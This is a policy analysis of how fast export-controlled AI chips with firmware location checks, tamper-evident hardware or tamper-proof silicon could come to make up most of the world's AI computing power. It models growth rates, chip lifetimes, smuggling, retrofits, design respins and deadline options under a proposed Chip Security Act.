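The world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20.2 million H100 chips on 31 March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is a better guide to the next few years than an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year, which covers the whole period since 2022 and so includes the surge that followed ChatGPT.

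Even that rate may not last until the first governed generation ships. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold each year from March 2026 to September 2030, it would end up about 60 times as large. The chips in an earlier total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Sixty times as much computing power would therefore need hundreds of gigawatts, unless chips became far more efficient.

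The table below covers several growth rates, assuming that chips last five years and every new chip is governed. In each cell, the first figure assumes an immediate switch to governed chips and the second assumes a one-year ramp.

| Yearly growth in computing power shipped | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Months to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before or after time zero | 20% / 10% | 40% / 30% | 60% / 50% | 30 / 36 |
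| 1.5 times | 38% / 20% | 64% / 52% | 81% / 73% | 17 / 23 |
| 2 times | 52% / 29% | 77% / 66% | 90% / 85% | 11 / 18 |
| 2.5 times | 61% / 35% | 85% / 75% | 95% / 90% | 9 / 15 |
| 2.5 times until time zero, then none | 48% / 24% | 66% / 50% | 77% / 64% | 13 / 24 |

The last row tests a pessimistic case, in which growth stops on the day the first governed chip ships. Coverage would still reach half in about two years with a ramp, because past growth would leave a fairly small and young stock of ungoverned chips to outnumber. Epoch AI's sales table shows the same pattern. Makers sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, they would match all the sales the table records since 2022 in about 13 months.

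A fall in sales would cause a longer delay. If shipments halved at time zero and stayed at that level, governed chips would take nearly three years to make up half of the computing power in use, assuming a ramp.

According to Ansari, CNAS more cautiously estimates that sufficiently widespread deployment would take a further four years. With a one-year ramp, the formula gives about 94% coverage after four years if shipments double each year and 97% if they grow 2.5-fold. Four years therefore looks right for covering nearly all computing power but too long for a simple majority.

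### Blackwell as a test of the formula

Nvidia's Blackwell chips show how quickly a new generation can take over. They made up 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, their first on the market, and 95% in the third quarter of 2025. By then, they accounted for about 54% of the computing power in Nvidia accelerators sold since the start of 2022. The formula gives a new generation a share of between 35% and 61% after one year at current growth, depending on how quickly sales shift to the new chips.

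These percentages come from adding up Epoch AI's estimates, which are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction for most chips. They also count chips when they are sold, and buyers can take months to install them. On the other hand, Epoch AI's table may undercount Blackwells. It lists about 2.5 million through late October 2025, while Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure of 3 million.

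Buyers chose Blackwell because it was faster and cost less for the same work. A new generation of governed chips would probably spread as quickly if it offered a similar improvement. If it were only an old chip with a security block added, customers would have a reason to keep ordering the version without the block, and only the law would stop them.

### How long accelerators last

Five years is a reasonable assumption for how long an AI chip stays in service, but nobody has good public data on when data centres retire their chips. Epoch AI says the chips generally last several years but that the exact figure is controversial, and it doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals.

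Company accounts are one guide to how long servers stay in use, though a server may keep running after its cost has been written off. In 2025, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened its schedule for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic.

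Failures probably don't force most accelerators out of service within five years. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the job 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, and at that rate about 62% would still work after five years. The real losses were probably smaller, since technicians can fix some faults.

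Old accelerators also stay in use and in demand. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* still counts 41,208 of them in the clusters it tracks, though it calls them a legacy fleet. The A100 also made up about a third of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 in CNAS's model, and about a sixth in a later model from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

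While shipments are growing fast, the service life of chips hardly affects the governed share of computing power. If shipments grow 2.5-fold each year and every new chip is governed, the share after the first year is 64% when chips last three years and 60% when they last eight. Without growth, those shares would be 33% and about 13%. Service life has a much larger effect on how many ungoverned chips remain in use.

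### Chips or computing power, exports or the world

The answer depends heavily on what a regulator counts. Blackwell's first year gives three different results from the same sales:

| What is counted | Blackwell's share at the end of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's accelerators | 25% |
| Computing power of Nvidia's accelerators | 54% |
| Computing power of all accelerators in Epoch AI's table | 35% |

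The first two differ because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Across all makers, the number of accelerators sold rose by about a fifth between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, while their combined computing power almost tripled. If the number sold keeps growing by a fifth each year, coverage counted in chips would be 28%, 51% and 70% after one, two and three years, even with no ramp.

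Computing power is a better measure than the number of chips for most export-control purposes, since one new chip can replace several old ones. But an investigator looking for missing hardware has to account for individual chips, and it would take longer for most chips to be governed than for governed chips to supply most of the computing power.

Measuring chips by peak speed may understate how quickly old ones lose importance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, chips less than a year old would provide about 78% of it.

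Geography makes the biggest difference. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, which leaves about 18% elsewhere. If those shares hold for new chips, and makers leave the controls out of chips they sell in the United States, then the worldwide value of a can't exceed 28%. Coverage would be at most 17% in the first year and would never rise above 28%. In practice the ceiling would be closer to 20%, because US rules don't reach the chips that China makes for itself.

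If a regulator counts only exports from the United States and its partners, which leaves out the domestic chips, the governed share could be close to 100%. This is the fairest test of the Act, which deals with diversion abroad. But it doesn't measure what share of the world's AI could run on ungoverned hardware, and a treaty to limit AI development would need that figure.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and some of it is in their data centres abroad. These five companies could greatly raise coverage by asking for the same controls in all their data centres. But they would also be the easiest owners for an inspector to deal with, so covering their chips would do less to stop smuggling than their share of computing power suggests.

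How much computing power the controls cover also depends on which makers adopt them. Nvidia supplied about 65% of the computing power in the sales table, so a control that only Nvidia adopted could cover at most that share. Nvidia's share may fall, since Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese chips add little to the world total for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They matter far more inside China, where Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading legal source in 2025.

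### Purchases before the deadline

Buyers who dislike the controls may stock up before the requirement starts. Suppose they bring forward everything they would have bought in the first three months. With 2.5-fold yearly growth and no ramp, coverage would then be 50% instead of 61% after one year, and 81% instead of 85% after two. The effect on coverage fades, but the buyers keep their ungoverned chips.

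Past restrictions offer some evidence of this behaviour. Nvidia made the H800 and then the H20 for Chinese customers, each to comply with the export rules of its time. Epoch AI estimates these sales:

| Quarter | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two quarters before the new restriction | 32,275 | 325,386 |
| Last full quarter before it | 56,780 | 362,365 |
| Quarter in which it was announced | 19,971 | 153,073 |

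Both chips had their best quarter just before the government restricted them, in October 2023 and April 2025. This doesn't prove that buyers rushed to beat the restrictions, because sales of both had risen every quarter since launch, and H20 sales grew more slowly in the last quarter than they had before. Buyers may have been buying as many as Nvidia could make.

The Chip Security Act could cause a larger rush, because buyers would know the deadline a year in advance. Supply would limit the rush, since customers can't stock up on chips that are already sold out. Customers would also gain little by buying early if their chips already support location software and sellers later require it. The risk of a rush is greater for a control built into the silicon, because no update can add it to chips bought before the deadline.

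### Older generations that stay on sale

The share a depends on everything exporters sell, so it stays below 100% until they stop shipping the previous generation. Hopper chips disappeared quickly from the general market. Spending on the H100 and H200 fell from about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (in constant 2025 dollars), according to Epoch AI.

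However, export policy can prolong sales of an older generation. The Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China but opposed Blackwell sales, so it offered the older chip to the customers it trusted least. If it did the same with a governed generation, those customers would keep receiving ungoverned chips until the governed generation became the older one, roughly two years later. Coverage could be high in Japan and Germany while the shipments that most needed controls still lacked them.

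The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 accelerators for Chinese buyers by May 2026, so the number of chips involved could be large. A regulator could avoid this problem by making controls a condition of each risky sale, whatever the chip's generation.

### Retrofits and chips already diverted

A firmware retrofit is the only change that can raise coverage before new chips arrive. If owners of a share r of the old computing power install it, then

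```
new coverage = old coverage + r x (1 - old coverage)
```

If r is 50%, total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, and every new chip is governed from the start, coverage starts at 50% and reaches 80% after one year and 92% after two. But a regulator shouldn't treat coverage of older chips as equal to coverage of new ones, because older chips may provide weaker evidence of their location.

Retrofits will also miss nearly all the chips that smugglers have already moved. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for almost 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first started from known cases of diversion, assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, and gave a median of about 530,000. The second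 multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, and gave a median of about 700,000.

The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The detection rate is mostly a guess, based on crimes such as tax evasion. Trade records provide a separate clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

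These chips are about 3% of the world's stock, so they barely change how fast governed chips would come to make up most of it. But they provide roughly a third of the AI computing power in China, the country the export rules were supposed to keep them out of.

### Are the old chips a problem?

The argument for governing only new chips is that old ones become obsolete without intervention. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips become useless for frontier AI development in 2.7 to 3.9 years, which fits the growth figures. Smugglers' choices also support this estimate, since Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, their first full year on sale. A buyer who wants to compete with leading AI companies needs a steady supply of new accelerators, and controls on new chips would make that supply easier to trace.

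The objection is that coverage can rise without any old chips being retired. If total computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and chips last five years, coverage reaches 95% after three years, but 85% of the ungoverned computing power that existed at time zero is still running. Its share is small only because the total is almost 16 times as large.

A small share can also be a lot of computing power. Smugglers are thought to have moved 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is comparable to all the computing power that xAI, a leading AI company, had at the end of 2025. If the stock in March 2026 was spread around the world in the same proportions as purchases since 2022, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents were outside both the United States and China. Owners there could resell them for years. Controls on new chips might raise the price of old ones, giving owners a reason to sell them to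 smugglers instead of scrapping them.

Old chips can also do more as software improves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists legacy hardware among the practical problems of moving to chip-level controls, and cites a Stanford finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller and more efficient models. A fixed stock of ungoverned chips could therefore become more useful for cyberattacks or surveillance even as it becomes useless for training the best models.

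*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* raises the most drastic option for dealing with earlier chips. It suggests that governments might have to scrap them all if they need strong guarantees about essentially all AI hardware, and acknowledges that this would be very expensive. That seems disproportionate for export controls, which can work without covering every chip.

Governing new chips is probably enough to slow a rival's progress at the frontier, provided that growth continues and the older generation goes off sale. It isn't enough to find diverted chips or prevent misuse that needs only a few thousand accelerators. For those purposes, the number of ungoverned chips in the wrong hands matters more than the percentage of chips that are governed, and that number grows by more each year until the first governed chips ship.

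## What could delay the schedule, and how can a regulator plan for it?

Late decisions could delay governed chips longer than engineering faults would. A circuit fault adds between a few months and about two years. But a company that waits for the government to call for stronger hardware may not start designing it until December 2028, two years after the Chip Security Act is likely to become law. Under mid-range assumptions, chips with firmware location checks would ship 14 months after the law passes, chips with tamper-evident hardware after four and a half years, and chips with tamper-proof silicon after seven and a half years.

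### How often do chip projects slip?

Few chips are good enough to produce on the first attempt. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, surveys engineers every two years with Wilson Research Group. Its report *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts first-silicon success (reaching production without a respin) at 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. The great majority of respondents reported several versions before production.

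The 5% comes from a small sample. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, of whom 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The 5% is a share of the other 320, or about 16 people. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, too small to explain the fall since 2024. A change in who answered might explain some of it. CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects were especially well represented in 2026, and many participants had skipped some of the questions in 2024.

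Older results are harder to compare. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022, then switched to screened participants from an outside provider. The success rates Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, therefore come from a somewhat different group of people.

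Most projects also run late. A Siemens executive told Flaherty that 75% were behind schedule, and Siemens' *Part 12* reported 66% for 2022.

A regulator shouldn't apply these averages directly to Nvidia. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found the steepest decline in first-silicon success among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and large cloud companies. A company that plans for one respin can also still ship on time. However, Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that firmware and security problems have become more visible among the causes of respins. A governed chip needs more firmware and security work, so its schedule should include at least one respin.

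### What a fault cost Blackwell

Nvidia had to correct Blackwell in 2024. According to Quartz, Jensen Huang had told investors that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, ramp up in the third and reach customers in the fourth. In August, Nvidia said it had changed a mask to improve the yield (the share of chips good enough to sell) and that the ramp would start in the fourth quarter.

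The length of the delay depends on the milestone. The ramp slipped by one quarter, which is consistent with the press reports of three months or more that CRN's *Nvidia* describes. First shipments slipped from the second quarter to the fourth, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, says CEO Huang* (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that the fourth quarter was still within the second half of the year, the period Nvidia had previously announced.

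This was a mild fault. Huang said that the chip worked and that the flaw only lowered the yield, so Nvidia didn't have to change what any circuit did. If a licence check accepted forged licences, engineers would have to correct the logic, verify it again and send new samples to the testers. The corrected chips would take about two years to reach customers. Huang also said that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, which all had to reach production at the same time, and a separate security processor would add an eighth.

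Customers kept buying while they waited. Nvidia expected to ship more Hopper chips in the second half of that financial year, according to Quartz. If chips with built-in controls are late, customers will probably buy more of the chips without them, so a three-month delay also adds three months of exports to the stock that regulators can't track.

### Memory, packaging and power

Memory is the tightest constraint in late 2026. The bank Nomura has cut its forecast for this year's supply of Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, as 杨 (2026) reports in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*. Nomura blames the switch between chip generations as well as shortages of memory and other parts. It also raised its 2027 forecast for Nvidia's main rack from 66,000 to 75,000, so it expects customers to get many of the missing systems later.

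Shortages can also lead a chipmaker to change its product. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia is testing versions of next year's chip with much less memory. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that Nvidia lowered Rubin's published memory speed by about 13% in September, just as production shipments were due to begin. A certificate covers a particular version of the hardware, so a laboratory might have to test a sealed package again after a late memory change, even if the security circuits stayed the same.

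TSMC has nearly doubled its capacity for CoWoS, its method of packaging accelerator dies with memory, in each of the past three years, according to TrendForce. But the executive in charge of CoWoS now expects a shortage of substrates, the layered bases beneath the packages, to be second only to the memory shortage (Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS": ABF Substrate Shortage May Be Second Only to Memory* (2026)). Wafers will also stay scarce into 2027 and beyond, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

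Electricity limits how soon buyers can switch on the chips they receive. Nomura expects SpaceX and xAI to need about 7 gigawatts of new computing capacity in 2027, but 杨 notes that actual orders will depend on power supply, construction and financing.

A general memory shortage would slow the growth that makes coverage rise quickly. A shortage of only the newest memory does more harm, because the chipmaker keeps selling its previous generation, as Nvidia is doing with Blackwell, according to UDN. The Commerce Department can require firmware controls on both generations so that its rule doesn't depend on the launch of one chip.

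### Delays that only governed chips face

**Researchers could find a flaw after the chips ship.** Suppose they find a fault in the circuits a year after the first governed chip ships, and the corrected chip takes two more years. The chips already sold no longer count as governed, so the date of 50% coverage moves back by three years. A regulator can reduce this risk by paying skilled attackers to test the chip before exports begin, and by requiring that firmware updates can replace as much of the control as possible. It should also decide in advance whether flawed chips may stay in use.

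**Requirements could change mid-design.** Commerce can prevent this delay more easily than any other. It can settle on one version of the technical requirements, promise to accept chips built to it, and save later ideas for the next version. If it changes the requirements after a design freeze, the maker must either delay the chip or leave out the change.

**A chipmaker with little reason to hurry could delay the schedule.** Nvidia has resisted export legislation before. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his Gain AI bill, according to Eastland. But Nvidia can also move quickly under pressure. It announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds three days before the hearing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two reasons for a maker to cooperate, and a regulator can offer only one of them,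 which is that governments might let the maker sell to more customers. The other is that the controls could help the maker enforce its own terms, for example against buyers who connect cheap gaming cards to train AI.

**Buyers may refuse controlled chips.** Refusing is hard while accelerators are scarce, but it will get easier if supply catches up or a rival sells chips without controls. Some objections are reasonable. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expose trade secrets or help governments with surveillance. Regulators can reduce these risks by limiting what the chip reports and letting outsiders inspect the code. They have much less influence over a buyer whose own government forbids the chips.

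**Reversals of export policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to report large training runs, and Ansari notes that the next administration revoked it in January 2025. It lasted about 15 months, less than the time between a design freeze and the first shipment, so a chip company could finish a compliant design after the rule requiring it had been revoked. A company that designed a governed Blackwell-class chip for China couldn't sell it if the AI Overwatch Act banned such sales for 18 months. Commerce can't bind a future president or Congress, but it can favour controls that would be useful under either a strict policy or a lenient one. Location checks are one example, because they can help enforce a restriction or justify relaxing it.

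### How delays combine

Suppose a schedule has four steps that follow one another, such as writing the rule, designing the chip, certifying it and starting production. Each has a 70% chance of finishing on time. If the steps are independent, the whole schedule probably fails:

```
all four on time = 0.7 x 0.7 x 0.7 x 0.7 = 24%
```

The steps are unlikely to be independent. A dispute over what the control must do could delay the rule, leave engineers without a specification and prevent laboratories from writing their tests. Say there is a 20% chance of a dispute that makes all four steps late. To keep each step's overall chance at 70%, the chance without a dispute has to be 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%:

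```
all four on time = 0.8 x 0.875^4 = 47%
```

Shared causes therefore make it more likely that all four steps finish on time, but they also raise the chance that all four are late from less than 1% to 20%. If each late step adds six months, the average delay is 7.2 months in both cases, but a two-year delay is about 25 times as likely when the causes are shared. Adding a little spare time to each step gives poor protection against a delay that long. Settling the dispute early would help more, especially since a rule issued just after a design freeze can add another year.

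### Early, middle and late schedules

The schedules below are new calculations, not published forecasts. They assume that the Chip Security Act becomes law on 21 December 2026 with the June timetable, and that makers put the control in every chip they export. "Half coverage" means that half of the exported computing power in use has the control, not half of the world's.

Each cell gives the early, middle and late assumptions in months.

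| | Firmware location checks | Tamper-evident hardware | Tamper-proof silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment to start of work | 0 / 7 / 18 | 7 / 24 / 36 | 7 / 24 / 36 |
| Development | 4 / 7 / 10 | 12 / 24 / 48 | 24 / 36 / 48 |
| Corrections to the circuits | None | None | 24 / 24 / 48 |
| Extra wait for certification | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 / 12 | 0 / 6 / 12 |
| **Enactment to first shipment** | **4 / 14 / 34** | **19 / 54 / 96** | **55 / 90 / 144** |
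| First shipment to half coverage | 2 / 7 / 17 | 15 / 18 / 23 | 15 / 18 / 23 |
| **Enactment to half coverage** | **6 / 21 / 51** | **34 / 72 / 119** | **70 / 108 / 167** |

The inputs come from the following assumptions:

- **Start of work.** For firmware, the maker starts at enactment, when Commerce reports to Congress, or when Commerce issues its final rule six months late. For hardware, it starts with that report, the first assessment of stronger mechanisms or the second.
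- **Development.** The firmware figures are the time to write and test the code. Tamper-evident hardware here means sensors and seals on the package, board or server, with no new circuits in the accelerator, and published estimates for that range from one to four years. A first protected chip takes two to four years, including any wait for a design freeze.
- **Corrections.** Each correction to tamper-proof silicon takes two years. Even the early case includes one, because a control meant to stop a state is unlikely to survive its first serious test.
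- **Certification.** The late firmware case assumes that Commerce refuses interim approval.
- **Coverage.** Chips last five years, and the computing power shipped each year grows 2.5-fold, 2-fold or 1.5-fold. Hardware has a one-year production ramp, while the factory can load firmware onto every new chip at once. Owners of 40% of the older computing power install the firmware in the early case, 25% in the middle case and none in the late case.

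In calendar terms, the totals are:

| Route | Milestone | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware location checks | First shipment | April 2027 | February 2028 | October 2029 |
| | Half coverage | June 2027 | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| Tamper-evident hardware | First shipment | July 2028 | June 2031 | December 2034 |
| | Half coverage | October 2029 | December 2032 | November 2036 |
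| Tamper-proof silicon | First shipment | July 2031 | June 2034 | December 2038 |
| | Half coverage | October 2032 | December 2035 | November 2040 |

The early and late columns show the extremes, in which every step goes well or every step goes badly. The late dates are more believable than the early ones, because one hostile or distracted administration could delay several steps at once. All the dates for tamper-proof silicon also depend on someone finding a design that works, and nobody has yet demonstrated one for an accelerator.

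Of the factors a regulator can control, the start date affects the schedule most. If a chipmaker began hardware work when Commerce reports in July 2027, instead of waiting for the assessment in December 2028, both hardware routes would finish 17 months sooner in the middle case, and tamper-evident chips would ship in January 2030.

Slower growth in shipments could cause about as long a delay. If shipments were flat before and after the first governed chip shipped, reaching half coverage would take 36 months from that date instead of 18. Permanently exempting a fifth of exports would cause a shorter delay, extending the 18 months to about 22.

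### Will governments still have the leverage?

The slowest controls may arrive after governments have lost the power to impose them. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period is ending. The controls a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are the least mature. Ansari estimates that developing and deploying them would take five and a half to eight years, and production may stay this concentrated for only about that long. Governments therefore need to pay for the research now, before they know exactly how they will use it.

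China is the main test of this argument, and current figures suggest that the concentration is still strong. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output this year will be under 4% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output doubles every year, Huawei's would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year to match it by 2031, when the first tamper-evident chips ship in the middle case. Huawei's would have to grow threefold a year to match Nvidia's by 2034, when the first tamper-proof chips ship.

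Huawei's chips are also slower. According to the roadmap it announced in September 2025, its 2026 accelerators run 8-bit calculations at about half the H100's speed. The chip planned for late 2027 would roughly match the H100, five years after the H100 first shipped. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking more chips together, but that takes more electricity.

However, Huawei could weaken the controls without matching Nvidia if it offered enough chips to buyers who dislike them. Nvidia supplies about 65% of the world's AI computing power, so Huawei's share is under 2.6%. Buyers outside the United States and China have taken about 18%, so Huawei could supply at most a seventh of that market today, even if China kept none of the chips for itself. If Huawei's share of world output doubled every year, it could in principle supply the whole market by 2029. China's own shortage makes exports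 on that scale unlikely, but the threat of losing sales could influence US policy much sooner.

The leverage may well last longer than Ansari fears. The Match Act, another bill in the defence package, would restrict the machines that Chinese factories can buy from companies such as ASML. That could slow Huawei's growth, although Eastland reports that lawmakers softened the bill to let foreign companies service existing machines with US permission. Nvidia's chips will also keep improving, so a buyer who chose Huawei to avoid a location check might have to accept chips several years behind Nvidia's.

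Critics of export controls argue the reverse, that restrictions give buyers a reason to switch and Chinese companies a reason to invest. That argument is stronger against operating licences, which could let the US government stop a customer's computers, than against a cheap location check.

Ansari's warning therefore applies mainly to tamper-proof silicon. Firmware should be ready while the leverage is still strong, and tamper-evident hardware probably will be too if makers start early. Losing that leverage would also be less of a problem for export controls, because smuggled Nvidia chips will matter less if China can make enough good accelerators to fill its own data centres. It would be a bigger problem for a treaty, because China would have to put the controls in chips that it designs and makes itself, and US export rules could not compel it to do so.

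### Choosing a deadline

Congress or Commerce could set a fixed date for new hardware, or apply the requirement to the next generation designed after the rule. Suppose a maker launches a new chip every September and freezes each design 18 or 24 months earlier. The table compares what happens if Commerce finishes the rule on time or six months late.

| Deadline | Final rule in December 2027 | Final rule in June 2028 |
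|---|---|---|
| Fixed date of September 2029 | 18-month lead: under four months to add the circuits. 24-month lead: too late | Too late for both |
| Fixed date of December 2030 | Both comply with the September 2030 chip | 18-month lead: complies in September 2030. 24-month lead: three months to add the circuits |
| First design to freeze at least six months after the final rule | Both comply in September 2030 | 18-month lead: September 2030. 24-month lead: September 2031 |

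A fixed date is simple to enforce, and buyers can plan for it. But if the date is too early, the government has to choose between stopping exports and granting waivers, and makers will expect waivers. The US regulator faced this problem with its emergency-call rule and relaxed the interim targets for phone companies that weren't ready.

A deadline tied to the design freeze always leaves time to do the work, but it is easier to exploit. A company could claim to have frozen a design early, call a new chip a variant of an old one, or keep selling an exempt generation for years. Commerce would need confidential access to design records and a legal definition of a new generation. It should also set a final date after which nobody may export a new chip without the control, regardless of when it was designed. In the example, a final date of December 2031 would give both makers at least three months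 to switch.

Requiring firmware controls in the interim makes the choice of date less critical. In the middle case, these controls ship 40 months before tamper-evident hardware. If shipments double every year, about 93% of the exported computing power in use at the end of those 40 months will have shipped during them. Without an interim requirement, nearly all of it could be untracked. However, governments may treat the firmware as good enough and stop asking for anything stronger, so the same rule should set the timetable for both.

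Rewarding early adopters could get hardware work started before a rule sets a deadline. O'Gara and colleagues describe a government that worries about smuggling through third countries and considers restricting exports to them too. Reliable location reports could let it keep those markets open. Commerce could offer a similar benefit now in Malaysia or Singapore, where advanced chips have needed a licence since November, by approving sales faster when the chips carry tested controls. Chipmakers would gain little from this if Commerce approved chips without the controls just as readily. Faster approval should also depend on how well the controls perform in tests, or makers will build the cheapest control that qualifies.

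Regular reviews would let Commerce respond to new attacks without changing the requirements mid-design. The Act's assessments of stronger mechanisms fall in December, three months before a March freeze. If Commerce published them by June instead, engineers would have three months before a September freeze and nine before a March one. Each review could compare the false-alarm rate, the cost of unlocking a chip and the level of coverage with limits Commerce had set in advance. If a control missed its limit, on-site audits of chips already sold could begin at once, and circuit changes could go into the next design that was still open.
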